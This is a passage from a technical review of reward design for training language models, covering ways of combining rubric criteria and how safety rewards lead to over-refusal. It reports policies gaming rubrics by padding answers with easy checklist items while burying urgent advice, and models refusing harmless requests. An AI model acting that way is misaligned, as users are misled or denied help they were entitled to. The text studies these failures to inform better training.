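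In another test on HealthBench, training on the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2 percent. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Training on the essential criteria alone lowered it to 34.9. The less important criteria evidently help in training, so deleting them is a poor way to stop them from compensating for failures on the essential ones.

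### A higher score and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looks for damage that rubric scores might hide. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO and explicit aggregation, using rubrics of roughly 30 criteria, and took two measurements on HealthBench. **Coverage** is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, the figure papers usually report. **Appropriateness** is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, not used in training, for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

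Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the smaller model's drop came early. When the researchers repeated its training and tested it along the way, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

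The researchers also had two judge models compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 65.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 93.6 percent of the time.

### Easy criteria earn as much as hard ones

Under explicit aggregation, the expected reward is a weighted average of the policy's chances of passing each criterion. If a reminder to drink water and a correct triage decision have the same weight, raising the chance of either by 10 percentage points adds the same amount to the expected reward. The reminder is easy to add, while correct triage takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not have, so training favours the reminder. This would happen even with a perfect judge, unlike the imbalance in reward gains that Fan and colleagues measured.

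The incentive is visible before any training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time and recorded how much the reward changed, in points out of 100. The two grouped rules in the table give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Criteria grouped word for word | ProRubric (grouped and rewritten) |
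|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases keep the meaning, so changes of about one point are probably noise. With a weighted sum, an answer gains 7.3 points for naming a checklist item and loses almost nothing when its most important advice is removed.

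Grouping removes most of the reward for naming items, but none of the rules penalises the missing advice heavily. One likely reason is that many groups had already failed before the edit and had no credit to lose. In these tests, grouping therefore helps mainly by reducing the reward for padding.

### Changing only the aggregation

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of care, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the whole group. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

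ProRubric changes the wording as well as the aggregation, so the researchers also tested two rules that keep every criterion word for word. One uses ProRubric's groups and requires all criteria in a group to hold. The other, implicit aggregation, uses one score for the whole list. The table shows averages over three training runs of Qwen3-4B.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
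|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
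| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria word for word recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the single overall score recovered 38 percent. All three runs with word-for-word grouping (31.9 to 38.8) beat all three with the sum (24.3 to 28.4). Both alternatives also improved coverage, so the weighted sum's loss of appropriateness was not a tradeoff for more complete answers.

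The pattern held for Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness was 29.5 with the sum, about 41 with word-for-word grouping, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score.

Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and added a small penalty for needless tests. This increased the reward for correct triage, but meeting any easy criterion with a positive weight still added to the reward.

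Halving the limit on answer length shortened answers by 42 percent but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. This is good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. Length could still contribute, because these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

A KL penalty restored appropriateness mostly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. At the strongest setting, 0.04, the policy trained with ProRubric scored 53.6 for appropriateness and 28.4 for coverage, and its answers were about as short as the untrained model's. The weighted sum scored 49.3 and 28.4. The gap between the two rules was wider at a weaker penalty of 0.01, where ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5 and the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A developer may need both a better aggregation rule and a limit on how far the policy moves.

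Supervised fine-tuning on sample answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data were not the source of the problem. Each sample was the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection on a rubric can be harmless even when long optimisation against it is harmful. The quality of the models that wrote the samples may also explain part of the gain.

### Why a grouped criterion depends on the rest of its group

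Let W_k be the weight of group k and W the total weight of all groups. With qᵢ equal to 1 if the answer satisfies criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, the grouped reward is

R = (1/W) · Σ_k W_k · (product of qᵢ over the criteria in group k)

Suppose the verdicts are independent and pᵢ is the policy's chance of satisfying criterion i. The expected value of each product is then the product of the chances. Differentiating with respect to pᵢ gives

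∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_k/W) · (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in group k)

The gain from improving a criterion is therefore proportional to the chance that the rest of its group holds. If a group has three criteria, each with a tenth of the total weight, then raising the chance of any one by 10 percentage points with a sum adds 0.01 to the expected reward. With grouping, it adds 0.03 times the chance that the other two hold. That gain is 0.003 if their chances are 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.024 if both are 0.9.

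The idea doesn't require the criteria to be independent. Fixing a failed criterion in an answer adds the group's full share of the weight if the answer meets every other criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. The average gain is therefore that share times the proportion of repaired answers that meet those other criteria.

The formula also explains a drawback of large groups of criteria. Satisfying a hard criterion adds almost no reward if the policy rarely satisfies the others in its group. When the researchers put all criteria into one group, the answers within about two thirds of GRPO's answer groups received identical rewards, so those groups provided no signal. POLPO was designed to avoid this sparsity. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups of criteria, but coverage was lower.

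Strict conjunction can't fully explain the improvement, however. ProRubric did as well when the judge could award each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, and one overall score isn't a conjunction. Under all the successful rules, no criterion earns points independently of the others.

A high score in one group can also still make up for failure in another. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, weighted 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that doesn't send the user to urgent care but passes the other three groups still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent. Possible causes count twice as much as the emergency only because the original criteria on causes had more total weight.

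### Where grouping helps less

Every version trained with reinforcement learning scored below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because extra material can earn credit from another group.

Part of the loss came from the rubrics' lack of a criterion for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. Adding one raised the weighted sum's appropriateness to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. It raised ProRubric's to 43.1 and the single overall score's to 44.1. Some improvement was to be expected because the added criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, but the aggregation rule still made a difference of about nine points.

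The effect also varies by field. The researchers scored 200 answers per field on four general criteria for appropriateness, one of which is whether everything in the answer is useful. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

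In science, the wording matters as well as the aggregation. Changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, and so did rewriting each criterion separately. ProRubric, which did both, recovered 7.5. The science criteria often ask for a derivation, so naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine. The policy could still raise its reward by adding correct material that nobody had asked for.

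Writing improved even under a sum, and the researchers don't know why. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully answers cover a research topic, the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. Collecting as many points as possible is a reasonable strategy when the user wants breadth.

All these measurements come from language models. On a set of physician-labelled HealthBench answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the average physician's 0.65. On complex responses it was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians.

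The judges scored the weighted sum below the alternatives, but most of their other results differ. GPT-5.6-luna gave appropriateness scores of 14.4 for the sum, 20.3 for ProRubric, 21.6 for one overall score and 22.4 for word-for-word grouping, which reverses the order of the three alternatives. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in 67 percent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80 percent.

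### Gates on essential criteria

Other methods from 2026 let one criterion cancel the credit for others. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to correct triage and a weight of 1 each to explaining how to reach emergency care, listing possible causes and advising rest. An answer gets the triage wrong and passes everything else:

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 |
| Two groups: triage with emergency care, causes with rest | 0.33 |
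| Emergency-care advice keeps a fifth of its credit if triage is wrong | 0.37 |
| No reward at all if triage is wrong | 0 |

The last rule is a gate, which *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to train a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional. The gate sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if at least two essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum. Additional criteria therefore affect the reward only for answers that pass the gate.

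A gate makes wrong verdicts on essential criteria more damaging. The trained judge model judged 95.0 percent of individual criteria correctly, but with about three criteria per question, it judged every criterion correctly for only 87.3 percent of answers. To reduce such errors, the system uses ordinary code wherever a criterion has an exact target, such as a number or a time. A language model extracts the value from the answer without access to the target, and the code compares the two. Without the code, the share of undeserved passes rose from 11.5 to 15.1 percent on answers that never stated a result, and from 18.0 to 21.2 percent on answers written to fool the judge.

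Yu and colleagues also stretch each criterion's scores within a group of answers before applying the gate, which can leave a nearly perfect answer with no reward. When every answer in the group is above the pass threshold on a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. If an answer scores 0.90 on two essential criteria and every other answer scores 0.95 on both, its stretched scores are both 0.5, so the gate closes and it gets no reward.

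The full system did better than training on the final answer alone. With three training sets, the average across 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The full system adds the criteria, the stretching and the gate together, so these results don't show whether the gate improves on a weighted sum of the same criteria. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint from each run by its benchmark average, which may inflate both methods' scores.

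### Vetoes for named mistakes

A veto works like a gate but applies to a mistake that the rubric names in advance. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, wrote rubrics for about 50,000 questions about images, with pitfalls that describe likely hallucinations or errors in reasoning. The reward is normally

R = α · (final answer correct) + (1 − α) · (weighted share of positive criteria satisfied)

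where α is between 0 and 1. If the judge confirms a pitfall, the response loses the credit for both terms. Under Gunjal and colleagues' explicit rule, falling into a pitfall only cost the answer that criterion's share of the points, and it could earn as many elsewhere.

A veto's usefulness depends on the quality of the pitfall it enforces. In Tian and colleagues' training, the judge saw the response and the criterion but not the image, so an error in the text of a pitfall could cancel the reward for a correct answer. Language models may also be poor at predicting which mistakes matter, which Gunjal and colleagues suggested as one reason their pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score.

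Tian and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways and averaged its scores on four measures of general and academic ability. Rewarding only the final answer gave 66.25, and adding the rubric to the reward for the whole response gave 67.74. The third version normalised each criterion separately and, where possible, credited only the text up to the sentence that supported the verdict. It scored 68.04. None of these comparisons measures the veto's effect separately.

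### Credit that depends on other criteria

Gates and vetoes cancel the whole reward, but Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce credit only for criteria that depend on a failed one. For example, using evidence well deserves little credit if the facts are wrong. Penalties can also depend on other criteria. A penalty for omitting medical uncertainty makes sense mainly when the answer gives medical advice. A weighted sum counts these credits and penalties regardless, which Lv and colleagues call false credit propagation.

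Their method, GEAR (graphical event aggregation for rubric rewards), has four steps:

1. Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric, with arrows from conditions to the criteria that depend on them.
2. The judge gives each criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. Working along the arrows, the algorithm multiplies pᵢ by a factor q + (1 − q)λ for each condition, where q is the condition's own adjusted score. The constant λ is the share of credit that survives if the condition fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the criterion applies only when the condition holds.
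4. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight.

Suppose the use of evidence scores 0.9, but its strong prerequisite, factual accuracy, scores 0.3. The factor is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40. Setting every λ to 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum. Setting every λ to 0 and using pass-or-fail verdicts for the conditions gives hard gating, in which a failed condition removes all credit from the criteria that depend on it.

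GEAR isn't always monotonic. If giving medical advice activates a penalty for omitting the uncertainty, a higher score for giving advice can lower the total. This is intended, and a weighted sum can't do it without a new criterion for the combination of giving advice and omitting the uncertainty.

The researchers trained two models on tasks in medicine, writing and law, using the same rubrics and judges for every aggregation rule. The table gives scores averaged over the three fields and three training runs.

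| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the sum, probably because one mistaken fail can remove the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 cases with human labels, hard gating kept 23 percent of the credit that should have counted, while GEAR kept 65 percent. This seems to conflict with the success of grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One possible explanation is that judging a group as a whole leads to fewer fatal errors than multiplying separate verdicts, but neither study tested this.

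The arrows in the graph carry useful information. With Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench questions, GEAR scored 62.9, the weighted sum scored 56.7, and a graph with randomly rearranged arrows scored 55.8. Two people checked 180 arrows and judged 91.7 percent of them valid, but this check couldn't show how many dependencies the graphs had missed.

A developer can get about half the benefit of GEAR with an ordinary sum by writing each condition into the text of the criteria that depend on it, for example "cites evidence for claims that are correct". When the researchers did this, the score averaged over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

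People also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which rule each model was trained with. When they had a preference, they chose GEAR's answer 72.9 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence than a judge model's scores, but it compares GEAR with a model trained on a weighted sum, which in medicine can be worse than no training. The benchmark scores can't replace a comparison with the untrained model, because they come largely from the same kind of rubric as the training reward.

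### Verdicts as evidence about quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a verdict as evidence instead of points. Item response theory is the statistical theory behind many school and university tests. It assumes that each candidate has one underlying ability and that questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. The new method, Rubric Response Theory, replaces candidates with answers and questions with criteria. An answer of quality z passes criterion j with probability

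P(pass) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is its discrimination and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's text, and training keeps updating it with new verdicts. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts, with a normal distribution around zero as the starting assumption.

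Suppose two criteria have equal points and a difficulty of 0, but their discriminations are 2 and 0.5. A sum gives the same score to an answer that passes only the first criterion and an answer that passes only the second. With a starting variance of 1, the estimated quality is 0.36 for the first answer and −0.36 for the second.

The method resembles a weighted sum. If it used a logistic curve instead of Φ, it would rank the responses to a prompt exactly as a sum weighted by the discriminations does. With Φ, difficulty also affects the ranking. With either curve, passing another criterion always raises the reward.

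With Qwen3.5-4B, the trained policy satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the usual sum, averaged over four datasets in medicine, science and general tasks. On the hardest medical and scientific criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The same estimates can also reduce the number of verdicts needed. After each verdict, the method next checks the criterion that should reveal most about the current answers. With half the usual verdicts, the policy's average score was within 0.1 points of that of a policy trained on the sum with all of them.

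These results come from one training run per condition and measure how many criteria the answers satisfy. This is a measure of coverage, so it could miss the kind of damage that appeared on the physicians' criteria. Estimating a separate discrimination for each criterion also did little to help the researchers predict a missing verdict from the others. Their predictions ranked a random pass above a random fail 79.5 percent of the time with the estimated discriminations and 79.4 percent of the time when all criteria had the same discrimination.

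A more basic concern is that the model assumes all criteria measure one shared quality. A criterion's discrimination reflects how closely it tracks the others, which can differ greatly from how much it matters to the user. If correct triage is almost unrelated to passing the other 30 items on a checklist, the model will estimate a low discrimination for it, and the reward will barely change when an answer tells a patient having a heart attack to go to bed.

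## Over-caution: how vetoes and safety scores lead to refusal

A chatbot that replies "I can't help with medical questions" gives no false information, recommends no dangerous drug and insults nobody. Most safety components will rate that reply as acceptable, even if the patient has chest pain and needs to be told to call an ambulance. A long, useful answer can lose points on every component, so a strict rule for combining the scores tends to favour the refusal. This can lead to over-refusal, in which a model declines requests it could have answered safely.

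The rating scale in *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which runs from −3 to 3, shows how a refusal usually scores. Harmful replies get negative scores, a plain refusal gets 0 or 1, and replies that also warn and advise the user get the top scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores for a plain refusal become 0.5 and 0.67.

When safety is the only reward, a model gets no extra reward for answering. In early training runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model only on harmful prompts, with rewards from an automatic moderation tool that scores how harmful a text is. When a user asks how to make a petrol bomb, a blank reply gets full marks, as do "I'm sorry" and "Cocktails are sweet". The reward quickly levelled off, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Unlike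 the attractors that kept the delivery robot waiting, this failure doesn't require any wrong value estimates and can happen even when every safety score is accurate.

### Twenty vetoes

Errors in the scores make the problem worse. Suppose a reward has 20 vetoes, each of which wrongly fires on 5 percent of good answers. If the errors are independent, the share of good answers that pass all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

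A short refusal contains almost nothing that could trigger a veto. If a good answer earns 1 when it passes every veto and 0 when it doesn't, answering earns 0.36 on average. The policy therefore does better with a refusal that reliably earns 0.4, even though each veto correctly passes 95 percent of good answers.

The pass rate depends heavily on whether the vetoes fire independently. If they all fired on the same answers, 95 percent would pass. The errors may also follow a pattern that the policy can learn. If one veto tends to fire whenever an answer mentions a dose, the policy can leave out doses and keep the rest of the answer, so over-caution can show up as vagueness as well as refusal.

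A developer would have to reduce each veto's error rate to about 0.5 percent to let 90 percent of good answers through. An easier remedy is to reject an answer only if at least two vetoes fire, which raises the share of good answers that pass from 36 to 74 percent. But this also lets through harmful answers that only one veto detects.

### A minimum over noisy scores

A minimum has the same weakness even without any pass mark. Suppose an answer is truly worth 0.7 on each of ten components, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. The lowest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the expected minimum is

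0.7 − 1.54 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47

A refusal that reliably scores 0.5 on all ten components has the higher expected reward and would win about 62 percent of single comparisons, even though it is truly worse on every component. The same downward bias affects a minimum over several copies of one reward model.

The bias grows with the number of components. With six, the expected minimum is 0.51 and the answer still wins on average. With seven, the expected minimum drops just below 0.5 and the answer loses on average. A developer who splits a safety criterion into finer parts can therefore make the policy more cautious without changing what any part measures.

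Neither an average nor a product would cause this reversal. In an average, the errors cancel and the answer keeps its lead of 0.7 to 0.5. The expected product of independent scores is the product of their expected values, which is 0.028 for the answer and 0.001 for the refusal. A developer who wants to keep the minimum can judge each component four times and average the results. If the errors are independent, this halves the noise and raises the expected minimum to 0.58. Repeated judging doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

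### Weighing helpfulness against harmlessness

Developers usually discourage refusal by adding a score for helpfulness. If they combine the scores with a weighted sum, they need a weight that makes the policy refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on helpfulness in a weighted sum, and suppose a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. On a harmful request, full compliance scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, so refusal wins if w is above 0.474. On a harmless request, suppose a good answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness. If the safety model gives it 0.9, answering wins if w is below 0.875, so any weight between 0.474 and 0.875 handles both requests correctly. If the safety model gives it only 0.4 because the topic sounds dangerous, the upper limit falls to 0.54. At 0.2, the upper limit is 0.467, which is below the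 0.474 needed to refuse the harmful request, so no weight handles both correctly.

Changing the weight on harmlessness may matter less for requests that are plainly harmless. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with that weight set to 0.5 or 0.8. Their method calculates a separate update for each objective from people's preferences, without a reward model, then adds the updates using the chosen weights and corrects for conflicts between them. A cap stops the correction from giving an objective more influence than its weight allows.

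In one of the researchers' examples, a user had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended that nothing had happened. Both versions advised the user to apologise, listen and take responsibility. The higher weight mainly made the tone more cautious and less upbeat. When a user asked for a sexually explicit scene, the version with the higher weight refused in one sentence, while the other declined but offered to write a romantic scene instead.

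These are single examples, so we can't tell from them how often either version refuses. The kicked classmate is also an easy case. Over-refusal is more likely with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### A constraint with a learned penalty

Another approach replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues presented in 2024, has one model that scores helpfulness and a second, the cost model, that scores harm. The goal is to

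maximise the average of R(y), subject to C(y) ≤ 0

where R is the helpfulness score and C is the cost. For this to work, a cost of zero has to mean something. The cost model therefore learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or harmful, as well as from comparisons, which fixes the constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free.

Ji and colleagues extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Training alternates between two updates:

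1. Change the policy to increase J_R − λ·J_C, where J_R is its average helpfulness score, J_C is its average cost and λ is the penalty.
2. Change the penalty to λ + α(J_C − b), where b is the limit on the average cost and α is a step size. Keep the result between zero and a fixed ceiling.

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the harm limit and falls once the policy is within it. If the weight reaches zero, training no longer rewards extra caution, whereas a fixed weight would keep rewarding it. In the reported training run, the weight quickly reached its maximum, then oscillated, and finally declined to zero.

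With a learned penalty, the trained model beat the original on both helpfulness and safety about 70 percent of the time, almost regardless of the penalty's starting value. With a fixed penalty, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish.

In exchange, the developer gives up control over individual answers, because the penalty depends only on the average cost, even though the constraint as written applies to every answer. Nine refusals with a cost of −0.5 each and one seriously harmful answer with a cost of 4 have an average cost of −0.05, which satisfies a limit of zero. Unnecessary refusals can therefore offset harmful answers elsewhere. The cost model also makes mistakes, and after training on 30,000 preference pairs, it correctly classified answers as safe or harmful 89.7 percent of the time.

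### How often the trained models refuse

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, measured refusals directly. They asked models based on Llama-3.1-8B questions from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that almost never call for a refusal. They compared five methods:

- Safe RLHF.
- Reward Soup, which trains one policy for each reward and averages the policies' parameters.
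- BFPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, using a single ranking that combines helpfulness and harmlessness.
- A safety-first rule, which also trains directly on preference pairs but considers helpfulness only when both answers are safe.
- Their own method, preference vectors. It trains one model to be helpful and another on the same data with the labels reversed, and subtracts the second model's parameters from the first's. It does the same for harmlessness, then adds both differences to the original model.

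GPT-4o judged the answers. For the two ratings in the table, higher is better.

| Method | Refused harmless questions | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 21.2% | 8.44 | 5.94 |
| Reward Soup | 18.9% | 8.60 | 5.81 |
| Preference vectors | 10.1% | 8.04 | 6.09 |
| Safety first | 6.7% | 6.53 | 5.60 |
| BFPO | 6.5% | 5.94 | 5.42 |

The two methods with the fewest refusals were also the least harmless. Preference vectors had half the refusal rate of the methods that use reinforcement learning, but were somewhat less harmless.

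Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning causes the extra refusals because it over-optimises the harmlessness reward. In a further experiment that supports this, they rebuilt the preference vectors from models trained with reinforcement learning against reward models, and combined them with the same arithmetic as before. The refusal rate rose from 10.1 to 69.8 percent.

Meanwhile, the average preference model scores rose from 3.25 to 5.93 for harmlessness and from 2.00 to 2.47 for helpfulness, even though the helpfulness prompts included TruthfulQA questions. A developer who watched only these averages would have concluded that the model had improved in both respects.

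### Different rewards for different prompts

Kim and colleagues solved the early collapse by sorting the training prompts in advance. Replies to harmful prompts get a safety reward, while replies to harmless prompts get a score from a general reward model, which favours useful answers. A refusal can earn full reward only on prompts where the developers have decided that refusing is acceptable. The researchers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 percent. A larger share made the model safer but also more likely to refuse.

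They then tested whether the split itself caused the improvement by using the general reward model for every prompt, so that one model scored both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two designs reached similar trade-offs between safety and refusal. Splitting the reward covered a wider range of trade-offs, so a developer could get a safer model by accepting more refusals, but it didn't clearly reduce refusals at a given level of safety.

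The choice of prompts made a clearer difference. When the researchers added harmless prompts that sound harmful, the models refused less and stayed about as safe. The training set had to include prompts that the models should not refuse.

In Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, the prompts are again sorted, but the reward for harmful prompts has two conflicting parts. The model earns up to 0.3 for harmful content in its reasoning and up to 1 for a safe final answer. The idea is that a model can distinguish an ambiguous request from a harmful one more reliably if it works through the harmful interpretation first. The researchers tried three ways of using the two rewards:

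1. They added the rewards and applied the total to the whole text. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, so the reward for harmful reasoning dominated. The reasoning became more harmful even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.
2. They added the rewards but skipped texts whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning became less harmful, contrary to the aim, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually go together.
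3. They applied each reward only to its own part of the text and normalised the two separately. The reasoning explored harmful interpretations without getting out of control, and the answers stayed safe.

The third version scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests. The first version scored 0.910, and a model trained without the reward for harmful reasoning scored 0.892. The first and third versions use the same two rewards, so the separation accounts for the gain of 0.02 between them.

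That measure is the quadratic mean (the power mean with p = 2), so a high score offsets a low one even more than in an ordinary average. Scores of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.906, more than the 0.9 that two scores of 0.9 give. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still get 0.71. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals.

The method also has the unusual drawback of deliberately training a model to write out harmful plans. In one example, the model reasons through the steps of blackmailing someone before it refuses. Developers would have to hide such reasoning from users, and it could set off any monitor that scans reasoning for harmful intentions.

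### Safe completions

Sorting prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones assumes that a prompt reveals what the user wants. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it doesn't. OpenAI's o3, whose safety training had taught it to classify requests this way, was given two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

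In August 2025, OpenAI described a replacement, safe-completion training, which it had used for GPT-5. The training first shows the model examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully complies with the safety policy gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets s = 0, and borderline cases fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains the refusal clearly and suggests useful alternatives.

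The product gives both scores a veto. With some invented scores for a request that could serve good or bad purposes, it compares with an average as follows:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

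The average and the product both rank the general explanation first. A bare refusal scores two thirds as much as the best reply under the average, but less than a tenth as much under the product.

The product acts as a safety veto only when the safety score is exactly zero. A borderline reply with a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness score of 1 would score 0.60 overall, slightly more than the general explanation.

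Credit for indirect helpfulness also makes refusing more attractive when the safety model makes mistakes. Suppose a good answer to a harmless request has a helpfulness score of 0.8. A bare refusal would score higher on average only if the safety model wrongly gave such answers zero more than 94 percent of the time. A refusal with alternatives would score higher if this happened more than 50 percent of the time. If safety depended on the 20 vetoes above, the good answer would score 0.29 on average, less than the refusal with alternatives.

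### Refusal training against safe completions

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test set was about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded four replies to each.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety barely changed when the intent was clearly harmless or malicious. Among replies graded safe, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and unclear prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in every group, by 9 percentage points for unclear prompts and 10 for malicious ones.

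People then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing OpenAI's policy or which model had written each reply. The table omits comparisons where the replies tied on helpfulness.

| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled comparison, the model trained on safe completions was as safe on these prompts as the one trained on refusals, and about half a point more helpful.

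This is good evidence for the whole approach, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The training examples changed along with the reward, and no version used a weighted sum of the same scores. A bare refusal also gets the lowest mark on the helpfulness scale, so much of the gain on malicious prompts comes from politer and more informative refusals. Only the small gain on harmless prompts is direct evidence about over-refusal.

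The controlled model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe, which we would expect from a reward that gives borderline violations partial credit.

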